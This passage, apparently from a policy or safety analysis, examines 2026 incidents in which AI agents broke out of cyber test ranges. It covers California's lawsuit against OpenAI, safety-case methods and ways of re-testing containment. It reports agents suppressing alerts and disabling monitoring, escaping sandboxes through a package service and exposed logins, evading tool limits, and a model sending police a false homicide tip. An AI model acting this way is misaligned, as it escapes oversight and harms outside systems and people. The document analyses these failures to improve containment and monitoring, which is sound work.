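This explains well why the harm occurred, but it mostly doesn't explain why nobody noticed. It could also explain a monitoring gap if the agents had interfered with the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Nothing published suggests that this caused the gap in July. The chain-of-thought monitors were not running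 on those tests, and the security tools that were running did raise alerts.

Blaming the models is compatible with the central claim, because trusting a model can amount to treating failure as impossible. AISI, for example, had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction.

### California's lawsuit and foreseeability

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It seeks court-ordered changes and 2,500 dollars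 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. But the first two were not rare, since many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible and OpenAI had trained the research model to persist. The chance of all three occurring together was therefore close to the chance of the messages alone, and agents had been exchanging such messages since May.

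On May 13, before the July attack, an agent in training used an accidentally exposed login to look for a file on Hugging Face. On May 26, other agents used six more such logins to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack, and it doesn't say whether any staff knew about these events at the time. The warning was in its records, but it couldn't have changed anyone's mind if nobody had read it.

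OpenAI has a better case on the details. Nobody could have named the flaw the agents would find in July, or predicted that about 700 of them would attack together. But staff could have foreseen the more general risk that agents that had got online once might do so again. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 public. If so, losing control was not rare. The figure is weaker evidence of what the company foresaw, because OpenAI found many problems by searching old records after July. The state is also a little unfair in saying that OpenAI became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face made its public announcement first, but OpenAI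 made the connection after an internal alert and then contacted Hugging Face itself.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers an explanation for the gaps that partly competes with belief in impossibility. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and pressed on. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If Bonta is right, OpenAI took a risk it understood, and nobody had to believe that an escape was impossible. But the complaint also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs, which is consistent with either explanation. When the people responsible miss a foreseeable failure, a belief that it was impossible may well be the reason.

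OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The similar failures at Anthropic and AISI make it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's culture was the whole cause, but they don't show that the risk was unforeseeable, since several organisations can make the same avoidable mistake.

### Evidence that could settle it

A missing monitor is weak evidence that a team thought failure was impossible. Suppose 90% of teams that believe their network is closed skip live monitoring, and 80% of teams that are merely rushed skip it too. Finding no monitor then favours belief over haste by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A design review that rejects the monitor because the network is closed can be much stronger evidence. If 30% of the believing teams but only 1% of the rushed ones would leave such a review, finding one favours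 belief by a factor of 30.

Other documents from before the incidents would support different explanations. A monitor that sat on a list of planned work for months would suggest haste, especially if the team had asked for more staff and been refused. A test plan that turned the monitor off to protect the scores would suggest deliberate removal. The on-call notes from June 27 would be particularly useful, because OpenAI has never explained why its staff thought the run could continue. The belief mattered if staff wrote that the agents could not get any further, but probably didn't if they wrote that stopping would delay a release.

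Some of this may come out in court. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence. California served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, quoted by Smalley, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Messages to outsiders are unlikely to contain a design review. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. It may also have a reason to produce some of the missing documents, since proof that its engineers thought the agents were contained would help it answer the charge of knowing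 recklessness.

Anthropic could offer a cleaner test without a lawsuit by disclosing how it chose which of its high-risk evaluations to watch live. It hasn't done so, but METR's investigators are in a position to ask. If Anthropic watched the tests it knew were online but not equally risky ones it believed were offline, even when its staff were equally busy, that would be strong evidence that belief in the closed network caused the difference in monitoring.

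## How a safety case can mark the claims it depends on

None of the organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 appears to have published a safety case for those tests. If Anthropic had written one, it would probably have included the claim that its models had no internet access, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence. But the usual notation for safety cases lets an author enter such a claim without evidence.

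### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The top claim might be "this test cannot harm outside systems". An argument breaks it down into smaller claims, perhaps one for each way the harm could happen, until evidence such as an inspection log can support each one directly. The case also needs context, which specifies the machines, model, and dates the claims refer to, and assumptions, which the author takes as given.

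Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a rectangle called a "goal", an argument is a parallelogram called a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a circle called a "solution". An assumption is an oval marked with the letter A. Arrows with solid heads connect a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context and assumptions. The standard states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

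### Where an impossibility claim hides

The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Every argument needs a few assumptions, but the oval doesn't show how much of the argument depends on the one written inside it. In one of the standard's examples, the strategy is to argue that every hazard has been eliminated, on the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". If that assumption is false, the argument doesn't cover the hazards people missed.

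In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a hollow diamond under a claim means that the author has not yet supported it. Assumptions don't get this mark, so an author in a hurry can turn an unsupported claim into an assumption, and the diagram will look more complete.

Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, suggests marking a claim as an assumption when another party deals with it. This is reasonable if the other party does deal with it. But suppose a contractor runs the test range, the network of machines on which the model is tested. The developer's diagram assumes that the contractor has closed the range, and the contractor's diagram assumes that the developer will check it before use. Both diagrams look finished, even though each party has left the claim to the other.

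An impossibility claim is even harder to spot when the safety case states it as context. "The tests run on the contractor's offline range" reads like a description of where the tests take place, and few reviewers will ask for evidence that the range is offline.

The 2021 version of the notation gives authors some ways to make such claims explicit. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), they can attach a separate argument to an assumption to justify it. They can also draw a dashed arrow to challenge any part of the diagram, and cross out a part that a challenge has defeated. These additions help an author who already doubts an assumption, but an author who is sure that the range is offline has no reason to use them.

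### Listing the ways a claim could be false

Eliminative argumentation judges confidence in a safety case by the doubts its writers have eliminated, an approach Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed in *Eliminative Induction*. The writers list every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) they can think of, then try to remove each one with evidence. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

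A doubt can be about the claim itself (one of the machines has an open connection) or about the evidence (the inspector checked the wrong machines). The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) adds doubts about the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the inspector may have checked the right machines on Monday and found no open connections, but the tests run on Friday.

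The method also scores a safety case by the number of defeaters, or doubts, resolved out of the total, so 3|5 means three of five are resolved. The list of doubts is much more useful than the score. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A team could raise its score from 3|5 to 8|10 by adding and resolving five trivial doubts while the two serious ones stay open. Even a 5|5 leaves out any doubt that nobody listed.

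*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) keeps the ordinary argument that a system is safe but adds an active search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The search can include writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is *not* safe. The finished case records the answered defeaters, and someone must explicitly accept any that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge confidence in the case by considering the logic, the probabilities, the challenges and the remaining risks together.

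*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes records of defeaters as helpful to later developers and assessors. If OpenAI had kept such a record for the claim that agents could not get online, and someone had entered its team's May sighting at the top, the July responders could have found it.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of the cyber misuse template by Goemans and colleagues. The fragment had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each one, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to roughly 5%.

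Leaving an assumption off the list of components in effect assigns it 100% confidence. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the seven listed parts all hold, but the argument also depends on an unlisted claim that warrants only 90% confidence. Confidence in the whole argument should then be about 86%, but the developer's calculation still gives 95%.

Developers cannot investigate every defeater at once, so the same paper proposes ranking them by how likely each is to be true, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. An open connection on a test range would rank near the top, since it would invalidate the whole conclusion and takes fairly little work to check. The paper also recommends that people from outside the company look for defeaters.

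*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents. Its method requires the person making the decision to list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on each item. Where they rely on somebody else's understanding, they must explain why that trust is justified. For example, a manager who approved a test on a contractor's range would have to write down why the contractor's word was good enough.

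The method also involves identifying simplifications that are not literally true and judging whether they are "true enough" for the decision. OpenAI's "no internet access" was a simplification, because it meant no *direct* access. That might be true enough for a test of a weak model that still has its safeguards, but it wasn't for a cybersecurity test of a strong model without them.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that using the method changed the system's design as well as the paperwork. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own method, and they did not give their tests of understanding to any decision-makers.

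### "Incredible" failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about when they may treat a failure as impossible. If a reactor's pressure vessel burst, there might be no way to protect people from the consequences. British engineers therefore try to show "incredibility of failure", meaning that the vessel is so unlikely to burst that they can discount the possibility. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* says that some countries use this and similar terms instead of "practically eliminated".

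Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't encourage such claims. ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024) tells inspectors that the claims carry a high burden of proof and cannot rest on "simple assertion" of a component's robustness. An operator may make one only if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, or if it cannot show that they would be acceptable. It may not use the claim to avoid studying the consequences.

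ONR also does not consider failure rates much below 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per year plausible for a pressure vessel, or much below 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ for a pipe weld. Experience can't confirm rates this low, much as 24 safe shuttle flights could not confirm NASA's figure. Even if the true rate were 10⁻⁵ per year, a hundred times worse than 10⁻⁷, 500 vessels would have an 82% chance of running for 40 years without a failure.

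ONR suggests sixteen kinds of evidence to support a claim that a component's failure is incredible. Some concern design and manufacture, such as proven materials and tests of the welds. Half concern a component already in use, including examinations to find defects before they grow, monitoring of operating conditions, a process for responding to deviations, and a review of experience at other plants. An operator who calls a failure incredible therefore takes on more inspection. A conference paper, *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components*, describes the requirement as onerous for companies that want to sell an established reactor design in Britain, since they may have to commit to extra inspections and material tests.

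A British advisory group on nuclear structures recommends several conceptually different lines of argument, much like those for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* calls this "Conceptual Defence in Depth". The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to judge each line separately and to look for anything that could undermine several at once.

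The international rules on practical elimination are similar. The IAEA prefers proof that an accident is physically impossible over proof that it is extremely unlikely, but a proof of impossibility cannot depend on active components or operator actions. Equipment that supports a claim of practical elimination still needs periodic testing and inspection, partly because someone may have made a mistake with it long before the accident. The plant also still needs an emergency plan and measures that limit the consequences of a severe accident.

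By that standard, hardly any test range would make failure physically impossible. A firewall has to keep running and somebody has to configure it correctly, so it is an active component that depends on an operator. A machine with no network hardware would come much closer to meeting the standard.

The IAEA also reserves practical elimination for accidents whose consequences designers cannot reasonably limit by other means. The failure of a pressure vessel can qualify because engineers can't build a second vessel around every one. Anthropic and OpenAI could have monitored their tests live, and both have since added or extended such monitoring, so under the nuclear rule they could not have discounted the failure.

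The comparison has limits. Steel usually weakens gradually, and ONR expects designers to choose components that give warning before they fail, whereas one wrong setting can open a network in a second. The system being tested may also search for a way out, so a test range needs far more frequent inspection than a pressure vessel.

### One claim written out

Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking skills on a contractor's range of 200 machines. Its safety case claims that "this test range has no internet access". That wording is too loose because it could mean only that there is no direct access, or no intended access. The first step is to write the exact claim the argument needs. The developer, dates and results in this record are invented.

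| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | While tests run, no machine on the range can exchange data with an outside address, directly or through another service |
| Owner | A named engineer at the developer |
| Evidence | Failed connection attempts from all 200 machines; a list of shared services and what each can reach; a definition of "offline" agreed with the contractor |
| Date | Checked on May 4; lapses if anyone changes the network or the developer tests a stronger model |
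| Measures that rest on it | Classifiers are off; nobody monitors runs live; the prompt sets no limits on targets; staff review only a sample of transcripts |
| If it is false | The model can attack real systems, and staff may not find out for months |

The claim's owner works for the developer because the developer relies on the claim when it switches off safeguards. The contractor can supply most of the evidence, but if it also owned the claim, nobody at the developer would have to read that evidence.

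An ordinary GSN diagram has no row for the measures that rest on the claim. It links an assumption to the argument it supports, but not to the precautions that people have dropped because of it. Listing these in one place lets a reviewer see that a single wrong setting would leave the developer with almost no protection.

The record also needs to list defeaters, with the reason for taking each one seriously. *Defeater Cards* (2026) finds that current documentation provides little structure for recording these reasons, which makes safety cases hard to review and audit.

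| Defeater | Reason to take it seriously | Evidence that would remove it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine's settings are wrong | This happened in Anthropic's tests | A connection attempt from every machine | Resolved |
| A shared service can reach the internet | This happened at OpenAI | A list of what each service can reach | Resolved |
| The contractor means something else by "offline" | Anthropic reported a misunderstanding with Irregular | An agreed definition | Resolved |
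| Somebody changes the network after the check | Staff change settings all the time | A check that continues during the tests | Open |
| The isolation software has an unknown flaw | This happened at OpenAI | None | Cannot be resolved |

The score is 3|5. The developer can close the fourth defeater by verifying the boundary while the agent is operating, as Raftari (2026) recommends in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* after comparing the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents.

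No inspection can remove the fifth doubt, and even a mathematical proof would only reduce it. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove properties of the software layer that passes an agent's actions to the outside world, but the proof does not cover bugs in the sandbox, operating system or hardware. The developer must either accept this doubt in writing or add a measure that works even if the claim is false. Live monitoring is the obvious candidate. According to the record, the developer left it out because of the claim, so the sensible decision now is to put it back.

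A completed record would still not cover other parts of the test. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) explains that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but that other claims need their own evidence. For example, the model might still be facing an exercise it cannot solve, which is how several of the 2026 incidents began.

### Objections and replies

Safety cases can become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod's did. ONR's guidance on safety cases includes an appendix on the Nimrod's "shortcomings and traps". AI makes the problem worse, because a model can produce a fluent record like the one above in seconds without anyone checking the network. Barrett and colleagues propose that reviewers test the decision-maker as well as the document, by asking them to defend the case without automated help and to find the mistake in a plausible but flawed machine-written argument. These tests sound useful,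 but nobody has yet shown that they work. For a claim like "no internet access", it may be enough to ask the claim's owner for the connection logs.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a way to make use of this bias. The company asks its engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*, so their wish to be right leads them to look for faults. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch may still prefer weak doubts that are easy to dismiss.

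Outsiders have less reason to hold back. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined Google DeepMind's public argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They raised substantive new concerns about how far the argument applied and how useful it was for decisions. This is good evidence that outside review finds problems, but it took about four person-months, and Irregular often has two or three days to run a set of tests. Developers could not review every test this way, but they could review claims that hundreds of tests share, such as how a contractor isolates its ranges.

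The hardest objection to answer is that a list of assumptions leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest several ways to find more of them. One comes from the chemical industry, where engineers apply a fixed set of words, such as "more", "late" or "other than", to each part of a process. Applying "other than" to OpenAI's package service would have raised the question of what agents could do with it other than fetch software. Somebody might then have thought of agents using it to leave messages, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

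Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the argument seems coherent only because it leaves out awkward facts or draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. They treat a decision-maker's unexplained unease as a reason to search further, and if the unease remains after the search, they list it as a defeater. This would at least give a junior engineer a way to have a vague worry considered.

These methods will uncover some missing assumptions but never all of them, and nobody can tell how many are left. That is a reason to keep some protection that doesn't depend on having found them all. An emergency plan at a nuclear plant can help whichever assumption turns out to be wrong, and so can a monitor that stops a test when any traffic leaves the range.

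## How a claim of impossibility can be re-tested

An inspection that finds a test range offline is valid only until someone changes the range or runs a stronger model on it. Since their 2026 incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have published new routines for rechecking such claims. The routines differ mainly in when the checks happen.

### Before a run

Anthropic's guidance of August 31, 2026 applies to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it follows the same practices. By default, these tests must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester has to verify this before every evaluation.

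The model then studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses before trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, internet access stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Verification shows only that the known barriers are in place. The escape attempt also gives some evidence of whether they hold against this particular model, which is the part of the claim that becomes outdated as models improve.

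Verification would probably have caught the open connection in the tests at Irregular. It would not have helped OpenAI, whose models used a flaw nobody knew about. A supervised escape attempt might have helped, since an agent reached a public website about three hours after OpenAI restarted its tests in July. But OpenAI was running a large number of agents, and a short trial could easily have found nothing. If a model escapes once in 1,000 attempts, ten trial attempts would miss this 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 later runs would still be 63%. Anthropic therefore wants partners to probe at length before an evaluation that will run hundreds or thousands of times.

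Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task as intended tend to look for other ways to do it. AISI is adding this check. Testers can't confirm a solution for every exercise, though. ExploitGym could not establish in advance which of its programs were open to attack, and dropping every doubtful task would also drop many of the hard ones that measure a strong model's limits.

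The prompt must tell the model which targets, actions and networks are permitted, but these instructions can be incomplete. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not mention ordinary forms, and the model used one to send the police an invented tip about a homicide.

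AISI has concluded that containment should not rely on a model to stay within the limits set for it. It is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, and says all its other evaluations already had them.

### During a run

Anthropic now has a classifier that looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A claim that a model has no internet access is therefore still tested after the initial check, since an open connection that someone missed should set off the classifier when the model first uses it. Anthropic asks outside testers to run a similar monitor.

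OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers how people respond to an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, so a severe alert they cannot dismiss should lead to a pause within about an hour. On July 19, staff took about five and a half hours to start shutting runs down.

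Much depends on who sets the severity and what happens if nobody responds. OpenAI is developing a mechanism to end an evaluation when paged staff don't answer, and tools to halt every run of a given kind at once. It also plans to specify who may order a pause and who may approve a restart.

### Between runs

A security invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no traffic leaves this network". OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test whether its most important invariants hold. The tests are meant to cover software, supporting services and configuration together, because the July agents escaped by moving from one part of the system to another. Existing security teams are doing the first assessments, and OpenAI says it is still moving toward fully continuous testing by agents.

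OpenAI has also tightened the claim. High-risk workloads must not have direct *or transitive* internet access, so a route through a shared service now counts as a violation. Automated probes will test whether the controls work. Contact with a tripwire, a decoy that legitimate work has no reason to touch, will be another sign of trouble.

Anthropic similarly treated a repair to a training environment as a reason to test it again. After the freeze in April, every environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. By contrast, OpenAI's rebuilt package service had gone back into use within days in July with its path to the internet still open.

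### After a run

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it encouraged other AI companies to search their old transcripts too. Such searches need checking, since Anthropic's first one, which it left to an AI agent for speed, missed the fourth incident. In its second search, a simple filter picked out transcripts with signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude read only those. AISI's search of its own records has covered close to four million messages, according to iTnews.

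These searches are possible only if someone has kept the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to incident investigators on request. An evaluator that stores only scores cannot check later whether a model got them by attacking a third party's computer.

### Tying a claim to a measurement

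Any of these checks may show that a claim is false, but someone still has to work out what else depended on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet, but the company kept running cyber tests that assumed agents could not reach it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, recommends *safety performance indicators*, each of which links a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written, and the developer has to reopen that part of the case. For example, a company could test the claim that its car almost always detects pedestrians in time by counting how often the car brakes late for one. An ordinary performance figure, such as average fuel use, can get worse without contradicting anything in the safety case.

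One way to check the claim that a test range is offline is to count connections to outside addresses during a test, with a threshold of zero. A single connection would then reopen the claim and the decisions to switch off classifiers and do without live monitoring. Under this rule, the staff who handled OpenAI's June alert would have had to ask whether the company could still treat its agents as contained, as well as whether to stop one run.

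*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these indicators for AI. The developer would write the safety case in a form that software can check. When the system changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, the software would identify the affected claims for people to revise. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, but warned that the initial argument still has to be right. An indicator cannot cover a claim that is missing from the safety case. No major AI developer appears to have published a safety case that works this way.

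Monitoring for rare disasters requires early indicators. A count of break-ins stays at zero until the harm has happened, but a count of blocked escape attempts can rise months before one succeeds. The count of blocked attempts would be evidence about a different claim, such as that models seldom test the boundary.

### Published triggers

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must explain in a report why each model's risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if those conditions arise, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, if there is a serious incident or near miss, or if new evidence undermines the earlier evaluations.

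The code counts incidents that involve a *similar* model, so competitors may have to reassess their own claims after one company's near miss. That would fit the break-ins at Irregular, where several developers had the same problem. But the report is due when a model goes on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and include any criteria that would trigger an update. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk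 of catastrophe. Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents.

| Published by | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The start of any cyber evaluation | The tester verifies the sandbox's isolation |
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last risk report | A new risk report |
| OpenAI | A severe alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes | Staff pause the activity |
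| AISI | A proposal to give agents internet access | Staff justify it |
| UL 4600 | A measurement crosses its threshold | The developer reopens the claim |
| EU code | A material change, an incident or near miss, or doubt about earlier tests | The developer updates the model's report |
| EU code | Six months, for a developer's most capable models on the market | An updated report, with some exceptions |
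| SB 53 | A year since the last review | The developer reviews its framework |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | A public transparency report |

The EU and California triggers require developers to revisit documents. A company could meet those requirements without anyone testing whether a particular range is offline, so that check still depends on the companies' own rules.

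### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a model escapes with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest escape rate that *n* clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If *n* runs produce no escapes, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the escape rate at about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs support a rate below 1 in 100, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000. No number of clean runs supports a rate of zero. If one run does escape, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the claim of 1 in 100,000 then needs about 474,000 runs in total, with no second escape.

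The rule assumes that the monitor catches every escape. If it catches only half, the developer needs 600,000 clean runs instead of 300,000. AISI reported that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox in 122 runs. Even with perfect detection, that result supports only the claim that agents try to break out in fewer than about 2.4% of runs.

New models weaken the evidence further. At AISI, the clean runs of five models supported a failure rate below about 7%, but Claude Mythos 5 failed at three times that rate on the same networks. There is seldom time to repeat the testing for each new model. At 5,000 runs every three days, 300,000 runs take six months, but METR was already testing Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

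Runs are rarely independent. An evaluation might consist of 300 exercises, each repeated 1,000 times, and a model that behaves well on an exercise once will probably do so again. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 300,000 runs are worth only about 3,000, and they support a rate below 1 in 1,000. (The correction is rough for events this rare.) If the repeats are identical, only the 300 exercises count, and the limit is 1 in 100. Messages between agents, as at OpenAI, add another kind of dependence.

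Many runs don't test the boundary. If only 1 run in 1,000 gives the model a reason to look for a way out, 300,000 runs without an escape contain about 300 real tests. The runs still support a low overall escape rate, as long as the mix of exercises stays the same. But they don't rule out a 1% escape rate when the model has a reason to look for a way out, and a broken exercise may give it that reason in every run.

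Independent barriers make a strong claim much easier to support. If two barriers fail independently, and each fails less than once in 316 tests, both will fail together less than once in about 100,000. About 950 tests of each barrier without a failure are enough to support the two individual limits, with about 90% confidence that both hold. The two barriers at OpenAI were not independent, because both relied on its package service.

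### Early evidence on the new measures

Most of the evidence since August comes from old incidents. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on its three July incidents, and they passed. But the company had built the monitors with such incidents in mind, which made the test easier to pass. OpenAI's estimate for its own monitor similarly benefited from hindsight.

Monitors with other purposes gave more informative results. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

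The offline monitor, which read the transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from it. But the monitor caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning would have made that incident harder to detect, which is a fairly good argument for running one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't.

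Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations to test whether its newer models behave better. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In other tasks that no model could finish without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models did harm in the hacking exercise only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world. Its automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

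None of Anthropic's production models carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which was the most reassuring result. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs, so the test can at least detect a model that is prone to attack. But the published margin of error for that model corresponds to only about 50 runs. If each production model was also run about 50 times, its true attack rate could still be as high as 6%.

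Events outside the simulations are less encouraging. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that had run commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Others had used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but Bot Mutiny reports that it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This was a sensible precaution, but it means that in October the company had not yet confirmed that its monitoring was good enough for tests on the open internet.

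None of the three organisations appears to have published how many pre-run checks found an open connection, or how often a live monitor correctly stopped a run. Those figures would be better evidence than a period without new disclosures.

### Costs and objections

Re-testing takes time away from other work. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its earlier security effort had led product teams to stop developing most new features. A connection check before each run takes little time by comparison. Long escape trials are harder to fit in when a testing firm has two or three days for all its tests. That is a reason to run them once for an environment that many evaluations share, and again when the environment or the model changes.

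False alarms can make a monitor useless in the tests where it is needed. The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three of the July incidents, but they react to the exercise's opening instructions, before the model has done anything, so nobody could run a hacking test with them on. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar weakness. If false alarms paged staff 200 times and each page took the full half hour, staff would spend 100 hours on them and would be tempted to lower the severity ratings.

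Closed tests can also be less realistic, since a model that can't fetch ordinary tools may look weaker than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but he had a reservation about the lack of purpose-built monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter: "You just don't test without monitoring." These views are compatible, since AISI could keep the connection where a test needs it, provided that something can stop the run.

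A passed test can do harm if people treat it as a reason to drop other protections. The three failed attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt package service were almost no evidence that the repair had worked, because even a route that worked 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in 1 case out of 20. A passed re-test is safer as a reason to *keep* relying on a claim for a while than as a reason to remove a protection that would still work if the claim were false.

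Re-testing can reveal that a barrier no longer holds, which gives a developer the chance to stop before relying on it again. But it doesn't make the model behind the barrier any safer, so Ajeya Cotra's objection to relying only on secure test environments still applies.

### Who does the testing

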